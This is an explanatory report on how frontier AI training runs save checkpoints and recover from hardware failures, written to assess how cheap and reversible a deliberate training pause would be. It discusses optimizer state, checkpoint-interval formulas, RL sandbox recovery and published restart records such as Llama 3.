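# Checkpointing, restart and the direct cost of pausing a frontier training run

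## Training runs and the argument that pausing one is cheap

A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. At the frontier, where developers build the largest and most capable models, a run occupies many thousands of specialised chips for months. Chips fail often at that scale, so developers save copies of the run's progress, called checkpoints, along the way. When a fault stops the run, engineers restart it from the latest checkpoint. A deliberate pause is a stop that people choose for some other reason, intending to continue later. Routine restarts are a reason to expect a deliberate pause to be a small matter too, but whether it is depends partly on the engineering and partly on who pays for the machines in the meantime.

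### What happens in a training run

Frontier models are neural networks, fixed arrangements of arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers called weights. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps that all follow the same procedure.

The computers take a batch of text, cut into word fragments called tokens, and run it through the network. At each position the network outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The computers then work out the loss, which is the average over the batch of −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. A backward pass through the same arithmetic then finds, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The full list of these numbers is the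 gradient. Last, an algorithm called the optimizer shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − η × u

Here η is the step size, and u is the gradient for that weight after the optimizer has smoothed and rescaled it using running statistics from earlier steps.

Training steps have to run in order, because each one starts from the weights the previous one produced. At ten seconds a step, a ninety-day run takes nearly 780,000 steps. Each step depends on the earlier ones only through the current weights, the optimizer's statistics and a few smaller items. In principle, anyone who has these can compute the next step tomorrow or next year.

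Developers first pretrain a network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The pretrained model can continue almost any passage but does not reliably follow instructions or finish tasks. Later stages fix that, and the one that uses the most compute is usually reinforcement learning (RL). In RL the model produces attempts at a task, such as a proof or a computer program, and a grader, which may be as simple as a set of software tests, scores each attempt. The update then makes the tokens in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less so. In the simplest version, it weights each token by its attempt's score minus the average score. Besides computing updates, an RL run has to run the model at length to generate the attempts, and where the tasks involve code, other machines have to execute that code.

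### Why one fault stops every chip

Training runs on accelerators, chips that perform many multiplications and additions at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia's H100 is the usual unit of comparison. *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, an analysis by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, takes an H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations a second and assumes that training achieves half of it. At that rate, a single H100 would need about 64,000 years for a run of 10^27 operations, which now counts as a frontier run. The model also wouldn't fit on one H100, since Llama's 405 billion weights, at two bytes each, fill about ten times its memory.

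So developers join accelerators by a fast network into a cluster and divide the work in two ways at once. They split the model, so that each chip holds some of the weights and passes its results to the chips that hold the next part. They also split the data: many groups of chips, each group with a complete copy of the model, process different portions of the batch. Before anyone can update a weight, the groups have to pool their gradients:

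g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Every group then applies the same update, which keeps the N copies identical. No group can begin the next step until the last gradient has arrived.

Engineers call this synchronous training. One broken chip halts the whole cluster because its group cannot finish its pass, so the average stays incomplete and every other group waits. Larger clusters have these failures more often. Epoch AI estimates from Meta's published record that an H100 fails about once in 50,000 hours, or nearly six years. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 would have a failure about every 30 minutes.

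### The size, length and cost of a frontier run

The leading developers rarely publish these figures for current models, so most of the public numbers are outside estimates. The standard measure of a run's size is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated on November 5, 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That summary is older than the November update, and one more year of growth at the trend rate would give 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

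Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, estimates in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a run of 10^27 FLOP needs at least 200,000 GPUs. The article also cites leaked data on OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, which reportedly trained for 90 to 100 days on around 25,000 older chips. With the speed assumptions above, 200,000 H100s would finish 10^27 operations in about 117 days. The largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s by Epoch AI's estimate, and could finish the same run in about 16 days if all of it were used. The length of a run therefore depends as much on how many chips the developer commits as on the model.

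Developers have let training runs grow longer. Epoch AI fitted a trend to 38 frontier language models released after 2020 and found that training time rose by about 1.4× a year. It judged that runs longer than about nine months are not worth doing, because methods and hardware keep improving. Its median estimates are that each year better algorithms multiply the value of a given budget by 3 and better chips multiply it by 1.35, for a combined factor of 4.05. If a run keeps the methods and chips it starts with, a developer who wants the best model by a fixed date can start later to use better ones, but then has less time to train. The gain and the loss balance when the run lasts 1/ln(4.05) years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's own median. Epoch AI expected frontier runs to reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. On that trend, a run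 in late 2026 would last between seven and eight months, though the wide interval makes this figure uncertain.

Cost is the least certain of the three. Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026. The most expensive run on the chart cost hundreds of millions of 2023 dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. The estimates include energy and the share of the hardware's working life that a run uses. A tenfold increase since 2023 is about a doubling every year, well short of the 3.5× annual growth in training costs that Epoch AI reports. Growth in spending on the largest runs may have slowed, but it seems at least as likely that the newest runs are missing from the chart because nobody outside the companies knows enough to estimate their cost.

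Other figures are higher. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Jeetu Patel, president of the network-equipment maker Cisco, puts the cost of training a frontier model at $3–5 billion, according to the Chinese market-news item *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时* from Wallstreetcn. The item does not break the figure down, and Cisco sells to the people who build these clusters.

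Estimates differ partly because they count different things. Epoch AI uses "training compute" to mean only the final run, not the experiments that lead up to it, which can cost more. It put OpenAI's projected spending on all research compute at about $9 billion for 2025. Some estimates also leave out staff. The 2024 Epoch AI study attributed 47–67% of a model's development cost to hardware, 29–49% to research staff and only 2–6% to energy. For a single run in 2026, the public evidence supports no range narrower than hundreds of millions to a few billion dollars. For comparison, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

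### Why the price of a pause matters

In 2026 companies began to pause or delay training deliberately. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a security breach had forced the company to pause its training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). In November Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model until January (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

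Governments may gain the power to order such stops. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that the US government should be able to block both commercial releases and frontier training inside companies. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, agrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), but he expects contested judgment calls.

A bill proposed in Congress would suspend advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. It would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, and companies would need its permission to work on "advanced" AI (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). Two other proposals concern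 finished models more than runs in progress. One is a Senate draft, reported in Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The other is a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

Anyone weighing these powers needs to know what a stop costs the company and whether the company can resume if the order turns out to be a mistake. An official can reasonably order a cheap, reversible pause on fairly thin evidence of danger, but needs much better grounds for an order that wrecks a billion-dollar run. Some proposals work only if developers can resume. Lifland, for example, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, use the time to seek an international slowdown with China,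 and resume only if the talks failed, as slowly as the race allowed.

### The argument

The case that pausing a run is cheap and reversible has four premises:

1. Developers save everything they need to continue a run, and they save it often.
2. Runs already stop and restart as a matter of routine, with little loss. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 3.1 405B spent about 2.1% of its training time on saving checkpoints and recovering from faults.
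3. A deliberate pause is the same operation as a restart, with a longer gap. A checkpoint holds the same numbers after six weeks as after six minutes.
4. The gap itself costs little. The developer can give the idle accelerators other useful work, which is called redeployment, and its staff have plenty else to do.

So, the argument concludes, a pause is cheap and reversible.

The argument is that a pause is both reversible and cheap. A pause is reversible if the run can later continue from where it stopped and produce much the same model as it would have without the stop. It is cheap if stopping costs little. Frequent checkpoints and the similarity between a pause and a restart support the claim that a pause is reversible. The cost depends mainly on what happens during the gap, and so more on contracts and payrolls than on engineering. Past restarts are evidence for both claims, since they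 indicate that reloading works and wastes little.

Whether a pause is cheap depends on the comparison. A pause that cost $100 million would add a fifth to the price of a $500 million run, but it would be about 1% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter. These comparisons cover only the direct cost of idle machines, staff time and a later finish. Even a pause with almost no direct cost could lose a company its lead. Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, ABC News reports. More than 1,200 AI company employees made a similar point in a petition for an international slowdown, writing that competition keeps any one lab from slowing down alone, according to Axios.

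Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose a developer stops a run and moves the accelerators to an equally valuable project, then finds two months later that its updated software no longer loads the old checkpoint. The pause cost nothing while it lasted, but the developer cannot resume the run. Or suppose the developer leaves 200,000 accelerators idle for six weeks, then resumes at the next training step. It has lost no training, but it still owes six weeks' payment on reserved compute, the capacity it owns or has contracted for and must pay for whether or not it uses it.

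## What a checkpoint holds and how often it is saved

The argument's first premise is that developers often save everything they need to continue a run. This is close to true for pretraining, but it needs more qualification for RL, because part of an RL run's progress is stored on machines that only generate attempts or execute code.

### The training state

A full checkpoint is a copy of the training state: the model weights, the optimizer state, the step count, the position in the data and the random-number state. The weights alone are enough to use the model or train it further, but each of the other parts affects the training steps that follow.

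Most developers of large models use an optimizer called Adam or a close relative of it. Adam keeps two running statistics for every weight: m, an average of recent gradients, and v, an average of their squares. If g is the latest gradient, then with common settings each step computes

m = 0.9 × m + 0.1 × g

v = 0.999 × v + 0.001 × g²

u = m / √v

and moves the weight by η × u. Averaging cancels much of the noise between batches, so in a run that is well under way m is usually much smaller than √v, and most weights move by a fraction of η. Now suppose that a developer reloads the weights without the statistics, so that m and v start again from zero. After one step m is 0.1g and v is 0.001g², and u comes out at about 3.2 or −3.2 for every weight, however small its gradient. The whole model takes an oversized step in a direction that a single batch decides. Adam does include a correction for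 the first steps of a run, which would bring u down to 1 or −1, but it fades as the step count grows. It only helps here if the developer resets the count as well.

*When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?* (2026), a study of training on hardware that is available only at scheduled times, considers three ways to resume without the full optimizer state: start the statistics from zero and raise the step size gradually, reuse the statistics from before the gap, or reuse them but shrink them more the longer the gap lasted. Saving the full state is simpler, and the study found that an idle gap by itself then changes nothing.

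The step count is used in that correction and also determines where the run is in its schedule for the learning rate η. Developers usually raise η over the first steps and lower it towards the end, so a nearly finished model that resumed from step zero would soon get updates that are far too large.

A checkpoint records the run's position in the data so that the resumed run doesn't repeat or skip any text. The machines that read the data work ahead of the chips that train on it, so some batches have left storage but not yet reached the model. If the checkpoint records the readers' position, the resumed run will never see those batches. *Check-N-Run* (2020) describes a checkpointing system for recommendation models in which the readers fetch an exact number of batches before each save, so that none are in transit. Reflection, which built the 501-billion-weight model Beam, records the last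 step that the trainer completed, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Its software can then jump straight to that point in the data.

The random-number state determines choices such as how the data is shuffled. Losing it does little harm to the model, but the resumed run will make different choices from the original. *CropCop* (2026) describes a small plant-health model whose developers had to train it in time-limited sessions. They saved the random-number state, the position in the data and a fingerprint of the configuration so that an interrupted session could not become "a different experiment" without their noticing.

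### The size of a checkpoint

Adam's two statistics take four bytes each, or eight bytes a weight. The weight itself takes four more. Chips do most of their arithmetic with a rounded two-byte copy of the weights, but a two-byte number holds only two or three significant digits, so most single updates would round away to nothing. The optimizer therefore updates a four-byte master copy, and a checkpoint needs to include it. At 12 bytes a weight:

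405 billion weights × 12 bytes ≈ 4.9 terabytes

1 trillion weights × 12 bytes = 12 terabytes

Two thirds of this is optimizer state. The total is six times the size of the two-byte model that a developer would release.

Others count slightly differently. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 bytes because it includes the two-byte copy, which a program can always rebuild by rounding the master copy. NVIDIA gets 12 by leaving out the master copy and including two-byte gradients, which the next step would recompute anyway. Real checkpoints can be larger than any of these counts imply, so 12 bytes a weight is best read as a low estimate. Beam's 501.3 billion weights should need 6.0 terabytes at 12 bytes each, but its full checkpoint was 7.7 terabytes in pretraining and 14.5 terabytes in RL.

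Even so, a checkpoint is cheap to keep through a long pause. At the $0.14 per gigabyte per month that NVIDIA assumes for storage, the 4.9-terabyte checkpoint would cost about $680 a month to store and the 12-terabyte one about $1,700. Keeping ten copies in different places would still cost a tiny fraction of what the run costs.

### How a save works

The simplest kind of save is blocking. Training stops after an update, every chip sends its share of the state to storage, and training resumes once the write finishes. The length of the stop therefore depends on storage speed. At 5 gigabytes a second, which NVIDIA gives as typical of shared storage, 4.9 terabytes take about 16 minutes. NVIDIA estimates that saving this way every half hour would waste more than $200,000 a month on 128 GPUs training a 405-billion-weight model. The GPUs would be idle about half the time. The example is extreme,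 and NVIDIA uses it to promote a compression library that shortens the wait by about 15%, but it shows why engineers have tried so hard to keep training from waiting on storage.

One improvement is to have many machines write their own pieces in parallel to faster storage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts a blocking save of a 70-billion-weight model at 30–60 seconds and a parallel save at 5–10 seconds. A larger improvement is to pause training only while the chips copy the state into the ordinary memory of the machines they sit in, which is much faster than storage. A background process then writes the copy to storage while training continues. The guide puts this pause at under a second.

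Reflection's version for Beam goes further and overlaps most of the copying with training as well:

1. Between two training steps, the program identifies what it has to save and starts copying it from the chips to the machines' memory.
2. The next step begins at once. Its forward and backward passes read the weights but do not change them, so the copying can carry on alongside.
3. Before the optimizer changes any weight or statistic, the program waits until the copy of that data is complete. Without this wait, the checkpoint would mix values from before and after the update.
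4. A separate process writes the copy to storage. If the training job crashes in the meantime, this process can still finish the write.

Reflection calls the remaining overhead negligible. Other published measurements mostly show that the stop itself can be short. *Goku* (2025), a report on video-generation models, gives under 4 seconds for an 8-billion-weight model across thousands of GPUs. The best-controlled comparison is in *GoCkpt*, where Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a very small model, with one billion weights, on one GPU and crashed it every ten minutes. A standard blocking save stopped training for 36.8 seconds. Their method spreads the copying over several steps, then uses the gradients from those steps to bring the older pieces up to date. It stopped training for 0.2 seconds and nearly doubled the number of tokens the GPU processed per second. Much of that gain comes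 from how slow the blocking save was, since a good conventional background save cut the stop to 1.3 seconds.

*DataStates-LLM* (2026) finds that even advanced methods of saving in the background still slow training, because copying data from the chips blocks other work and converting it into files is inefficient. *LayerCheck* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which checkpointing took up to 12% of training time, and 43% in extreme cases. NVIDIA says background saving is not yet widely adopted, so the results from Beam and Goku are probably better than average.

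A snapshot in memory disappears if the machine loses power, so Han and colleagues keep three copies. One in the machine's own memory survives a software crash, one in a neighbouring machine's memory survives the loss of a single machine, and one in remote storage survives the loss of a whole rack. To keep the fast copies small, their system saves compressed gradients at every step and the full state only every 50 steps. After a fault, it replays the gradients from the last full save. On a 20-billion-weight model, recovery took about 9 seconds after a software crash, 18 seconds after losing a machine and 24–26 seconds after losing the rack. Saving at every step slowed the training of 40-billion-weight models by 10.7–15.1%. These tests used only 16 GPUs, so the percentages may not carry over to a frontier cluster.

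A developer who pauses a run deliberately can safely leave it only once a complete checkpoint has reached remote storage, because giving the machines other work will overwrite whatever is in their memory.

A checkpoint is complete only if all its pieces come from the same step. A large cluster writes a checkpoint as thousands of separate pieces, and a fault halfway through can leave new pieces beside old ones. *Why Atomicity Matters to AI/ML Infrastructure* (2026) argues that training could never have reached such a mixed state, and that the damage may stay hidden for many steps. The usual defence is a marker that a coordinating machine writes only after all the pieces have arrived. In Han and colleagues' system, recovery ignores any checkpoint in remote storage that lacks the marker. *BitSnap* (2025) also keeps several snapshots in memory, so a run that fails while saving step 100 can go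 back to step 80.

Mixtures are not always harmful, though. Sun and colleagues save a layer of the model only when it has changed noticeably since its last save, and after a crash they rebuild the model from layers of different ages. This cut total checkpoint volume by a factor of up to 22.6, and the loss after a restart stayed within 0.54% of that of an uninterrupted run. But they tested post-training, where weights change slowly, and they forced a save of any layer whose last save was 1,000 steps old. I would not extend the result to pretraining, and a developer who plans to pause a run for weeks has no reason to accept a mixture.

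### How often to save

Saving checkpoints less often takes less time, but each fault then destroys more work. John Young published a formula for the best interval between saves in 1974.

Let C be the time that a save costs, T the training time between saves, and M the mean time between failures, which is the average time the cluster runs before a fault stops the job. Saving takes a fraction C/T of the time. A fault is equally likely at any point between two saves, so on average it destroys T/2 of work, and since faults arrive once every M, lost work takes a fraction T/(2M). The total waste is

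W = C/T + T/(2M)

To find the minimum, set the derivative with respect to T to zero:

−C/T² + 1/(2M) = 0, so T = √(2CM)

At this interval the two kinds of waste are equal and add up to √(2C/M). *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) notes that the formula holds approximately for any distribution of faults over time.

Take a save that costs one minute and a mean time between failures of three hours, which is roughly what Meta reported for Llama 3. Then T = √(2 × 1 × 180) ≈ 19 minutes, and the waste is √(2/180) ≈ 10.5%. Other intervals do worse:

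| Minutes between saves | Time spent saving | Work lost to faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.0% | 1.4% | 21.4% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 2.8% | 12.8% |
| 19 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 10.5% |
| 30 | 3.3% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| 60 | 1.7% | 16.7% | 18.3% |

The total changes little for save intervals between 10 and 30 minutes, so a developer does not need to know C or M precisely. NVIDIA says that most teams save every 15–30 minutes, which is within this range.

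John Daly later refined the formula to include restart time. *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) presents his version with M replaced by M + D + R, where D is the downtime after a fault and R is the time to reload. The paper also adds C to the result, because it counts the save as part of the interval. If D and R total ten minutes in the example, T rises only from 19.0 to 19.5 minutes. The restarts add about 5.6 percentage points of waste, which changing T cannot remove. Both formulas are approximations that work only when C, D and R are small compared with M.

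They also assume that engineers notice a fault quickly. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) shows that when errors take a long time to detect, the best interval is at least as long as the detection delay. A checkpoint written between an error and its detection may contain the damage, which is a reason to keep several older checkpoints.

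Background saving helps because C is the training time lost to a save, not the time the save takes to finish. *Optimal Checkpointing Period* expresses this with a number ω between 0, for a fully blocking save, and 1, for a save that overlaps completely with training. The training time lost is 1 − ω times the duration of the save. If the one-minute save in the example moves to the background and stops training for only one second, the formula gives an interval of about two and a half minutes and a waste of 1.4%. Because a fault during the background write sends the run back to the previous checkpoint, the run also loses an average of one more minute of work per fault, or 0.6%. The total waste is 1.9%, less than a fifth of what it was.

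That is close to the 2.1% that Epoch AI estimated for Llama 3.1 405B, although Epoch AI's figure also covers recovery. *MoFa* (2025) models the same effect on smaller clusters, using effective training time, the share of elapsed time spent on training steps that count towards the final model. With 32 machines, lengthening each save from 2 to 60 seconds lowered this share from 99.5% to 97.5%.

Because saves add so little overhead, their frequency is limited by how fast the storage can absorb them. A full write has to finish before the next one can usefully begin. Reflection says that it can save as often as its storage and network allow, and in practice it saved Beam every 250 steps in pretraining.

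A deliberate pause is easier on all these counts than a fault. The people who order it choose the moment, so they can save before stopping, which avoids the T/2 of lost work. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system, WeChat-YATT, that attempts an extra checkpoint when its operators need to take the GPUs back for online services. If an order allowed no time to save, a run that saves every 19 minutes would lose at most 19 minutes of training, plus whatever had not yet reached storage.

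### What an RL run must save in addition

In Beam's RL run, the machines that generated attempts accounted for about 80% of the job's resources. Most of the rest belonged to the trainer, the group of machines that updates the weights. The trainer needs everything a pretraining run saves. The other machines hold copies of the weights, which the trainer can resend, but they also hold work in progress that exists nowhere else.

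The trainer and the machines that generate attempts must use the same version of the model. Suppose the trainer saves every ten steps and crashes at step 57. It restarts from step 50, but the other machines still have the weights from step 57 and attempts that those weights produced, so the trainer would be learning from the output of a model it no longer has. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) explains that the run must instead go back to step 50, retrain and generate the attempts again, and that generating attempts is the slow part. Their system therefore saves after every step.

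Saving this often adds little delay because an RL step can take minutes or even hours, compared with seconds for a pretraining step. Chen and colleagues' save stops the trainer for less than 5 seconds. With a 5-second stop and three hours between failures, Young's formula gives a best interval of about five and a half minutes, so a run with longer steps should save at every step. Reflection saved Beam's 14.5-terabyte RL checkpoint every two steps.

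Unfinished attempts are harder to save. When the task is to fix a bug, the model works in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it edits files, installs packages and starts programs. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Belayer*, define the state of an attempt after k actions as

P = (L, F, R)

where L is the log of everything the model has read and written, F is the contents of the sandbox's file system and R is the state of its running programs. All three must come from the same moment. The log alone is easy to keep, but it describes edits to files that a fresh sandbox does not contain. Version-control software such as Git can recover the source code that the model committed, but not installed packages or running programs. And if a fault strikes during an action, nobody may know whether the action took effect, so repeating it could apply the same change twice.

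Mistakes here can corrupt the training data. In one example, Zhou and colleagues injected an out-of-memory error, which appeared to the model as an ordinary result. The model treated it as part of the task and changed its next action, and the real bug went undiscovered. An update based on that attempt would reward or penalise behaviour that had little to do with the task.

Their system saves the sandbox while the model is writing its next reply, because the sandbox's files and programs are idle then. In tests on models with 4 to 32 billion weights, recovering from a sandbox failure this way was 1.5 to 3.5 times faster than starting the attempt again. The system works only if sandboxes cannot change anything outside themselves, because restoring a sandbox does not undo changes made elsewhere, such as to a database on another server.

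For Beam, Reflection took the simpler course of restarting an interrupted attempt from its original prompt after a machine failure, which lost the partial work. The loss is usually small, since the median attempt in Zhou and colleagues' measurements lasted 461 seconds. Retrying the interrupted attempts matters more than the lost work. An attempt that takes an hour is far more likely to be in progress when a run stops than one that takes a minute, so a developer who discarded unfinished attempts would remove mostly long tasks from that step's training data.

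A planned pause can avoid most of this. The operators can stop handing out new tasks, let the running attempts finish, train on the results and then save. Machines then fall idle one by one while they wait for the longest attempts, which could take hours if some tasks are very long. The operators could also set a deadline and retry any unfinished tasks after the pause, so the run loses at most the time spent on those few tasks before the deadline.

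## Restarting after hardware failures

Published records mostly support the second premise, that runs stop and restart routinely and lose little time. The largest developers restart a run several times a day, usually automatically, and most report spending more than 90% of elapsed time on useful training. The losses are still larger than the 2.1% the premise cites, and a few difficult restarts seem to cause much of them.

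### The steps of a restart

A failed GPU usually stops responding, leaving the others waiting for its results. Software can't immediately tell whether the GPU is broken or just late, so it waits for a fixed time before giving up. The default wait in Nvidia's communication software is ten minutes, according to *FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Developers who know how long their training steps take can set a shorter limit. At Meta, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, used a limit of 60 seconds for steps of about 20 seconds.

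Next the software has to find the faulty machine. Meta's diagnostic tool works out which GPUs are waiting for which others, then follows the chain back to the one holding up the rest. This takes less than five seconds even on 32,000 GPUs. When Salpekar and colleagues injected about 1,500 faults into smaller test jobs, the tool picked out the right machine 97.8% of the time and narrowed the search to a few candidates in the remaining cases.

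The system then ends the training program on every machine, healthy ones included, and swaps the faulty machine for a spare. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that tens of thousands of GPUs starting or stopping together can swing a data center's power use by tens of megawatts, which strains the grid. Replacing a machine is quick if spares are ready. Without them, Salpekar and colleagues had to return all the GPUs to Meta's internal cloud and request a new set, which took up to five minutes. Alibaba reserves 6% of its GPUs as spares, according to *TrainMover* (Lao, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

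The new set of machines must reopen its network connections, because the communication software fixes its list of members when it starts. This takes longer on larger clusters. With Meta's own version of the software, it took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000. Less specialised software can be far slower. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 1,000 seconds for only 2,048 GPUs.

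Each GPU also reads its share of the checkpoint. Every group of GPUs that holds a complete copy of the model has to read a full checkpoint, so storage delivers far more data than the size of one checkpoint. For Llama 3.1 405B, Epoch AI estimates that this takes about five minutes, with 128 groups each reading 4.9 terabytes from storage that delivers 2 terabytes a second in total. The first training step is also slow because the programs have to compile code for the GPUs and read ahead in the data, and this step took Meta several minutes.

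Finally, the run repeats the steps completed since the last save. Salpekar and colleagues save to storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. *PHOENIX* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calculates from this that each fault destroys 16.7 minutes of work on average.

Lao and colleagues obtained a breakdown for production jobs on 8,192 GPUs from one of the largest cloud providers:

| Step | Minutes |
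|---|---|
| Stop the job and clean up | 0.52 |
| Find and prepare replacement machines | 1.50 |
| Load the checkpoint | 1.56 |
| Rebuild connections | 1.09 |
| Warm up | 1.80 |
| Total | 6.47 |

These figures exclude the time needed to find the fault and to repeat lost steps. They are therefore too low for a real fault but about right for a planned stop, where there is no fault to find and, if the operators save first, no steps to repeat. Other developers report similar totals. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a median of 9.7 minutes across 103 recoveries during pretraining: 5.5 minutes to detect the failure, stop the job and find machines, and 4.2 minutes to start the trainer. Salpekar and colleagues needed up to ten minutes on 98,000 GPUs. A well-engineered restart thus takes roughly six to ten minutes, plus the repeated work.

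Recent methods aim to avoid restarting the healthy machines. Xie and colleagues keep a copy of each machine's optimizer state in a neighbor's memory and swap in a spare while the others wait, which took about 40 seconds on up to 512 GPUs. Lao and colleagues prepare the replacement machine in the background, which stops a 1,024-GPU job for only about 20 seconds. Google used a related method in production, and *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that training continued on the remaining chips at about 97% of full speed, so an interruption delayed training by tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more.

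These methods make faults less disruptive but help little with a deliberate pause, because they rely on most of the cluster still running the job. After a pause of any length, every machine has to start cold. If these methods become common, developers may also get less practice at full restarts.

### The Llama 3 record

Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3.1 405B describes a smaller cluster than today's largest, but few developers have published anything as detailed. The run used about 16,000 H100s. Over 54 days of pretraining it stopped 466 times, or once every 2.8 hours on average. Of those stops, 419 were unexpected, or one every 3.1 hours.

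Later authors sometimes confuse these figures. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) gives 2.78 hours as the interval between Meta's hardware failures, but that figure matches the interval between all stops, including planned ones. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, which works out to one hardware-related stop every four hours.

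The largest causes of unexpected stops were:

| Cause | Stops |
|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 |
| GPU memory | 72 |
| Software bug | 54 |
| Network switch or cable | 35 |
| Unplanned maintenance of a machine | 32 |
| All others | 78 |

Meta attributes 30.1% of unexpected stops to faulty GPUs, but its counts, 148 out of 419, give 35.3%. The counts are probably right, because they add up to exactly 419, while the percentages add up to only about 95%. If so, GPU problems of all kinds caused 268 stops, or 64%, rather than the 58.7% that Meta states. Other work, including *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults, has already repeated the lower figure for faulty GPUs.

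Software handled almost all of these stops, and Meta's engineers had to do significant manual work only three times in the 54 days. They report effective training time above 90%. If that figure covers the same period, the run lost less than about 130 of its 1,296 hours, an average of under 17 minutes for each of the 466 stops, including the time spent saving checkpoints and repeating lost steps.

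The other 47 stops are the closest recorded examples of a deliberate pause. People planned them, nearly one a day, for work such as firmware upgrades, configuration changes and updates to the training data. ByteDance's engineers report that their own runs last for months and also need changes along the way, including new versions of the training code. Stopping a very large run on purpose and then continuing it was therefore ordinary practice by 2024.

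However, Meta's planned stops were short. They would have averaged less than three hours each even if they had caused all of the run's lost time. Some of the maintenance also avoided a long wait, because Meta updated a few machines at a time and then returned them to the cluster, according to Epoch AI. These stops are good evidence that a developer can stop a healthy run cleanly, but they don't show what happens after a six-week pause.

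### Other large runs

Salpekar and colleagues at Meta have since reported 678 unexpected interruptions and an effective training time of 95–97% for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. The rate was 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 machines a day, or about one per 83,000 GPU-hours at eight GPUs a machine. The Llama 3 run had one per 50,000 GPU-hours, so Meta's clusters seem to have become considerably more reliable.

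The automation still could not handle some faults. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 of the interruptions to numerical errors, including silent data corruption, in which a chip returns wrong results without reporting a fault. Only seven machines were responsible, but each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighboring weights out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values. The engineers found the faulty machine by identifying which one held those weights.

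Google's reports suggest that the recovery method strongly affects how much of a run is spent training. According to *Gemini* (2023), effective training time on Google's largest job rose from 85% to 97% once it stopped relying on regular saves to storage for recovery. The company expected silent data corruption to affect training every week or two. Hardware failures interrupted the Gemini 2.5 run several times an hour, and the chips spent 93.4% of the run computing. Google attributed about half of the remaining time to routine reconfigurations and the rest to rare cases in which the automatic recovery method failed.

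Beam did noticeably worse, with 77.0% effective training time over a 21.9-day pretraining run. At the median recovery time of 9.7 minutes, its 103 recoveries would have taken about 17 of the roughly 121 hours lost. The other 104 hours must have gone to repeated steps, recoveries much slower than the median and other operational events. Two later stages of Beam's training reached 81.3% and 86.1%.

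| Run | Scale | Stops | Effective training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | about 16,000 GPUs, 54 days | 466 | above 90% |
| Meta's recurring job | about 32,000 GPUs | 678 unexpected | 95–97% |
| ByteDance | 9,600 GPUs, three months | no comparable count | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 | not stated | several an hour | 93.4% |
| Beam pretraining | 21.9 days | 103 recoveries | 77.0% |

The ByteDance entry comes from *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, which also lists more than 44,000 detected failures over the same three months, or about one every three minutes. A job that takes minutes to restart could not reach 97% if it stopped that often, so the count must include faults that did not stop the run, or faults in other jobs.

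Smaller developers restart less smoothly. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training language models on a brand-new cluster, where faulty GPUs are more likely, and having to resubmit the job by hand after every error. It reports that hardware failures lengthened training only slightly, so manual restarts mainly took up the developers' attention.

### A 504-GPU run

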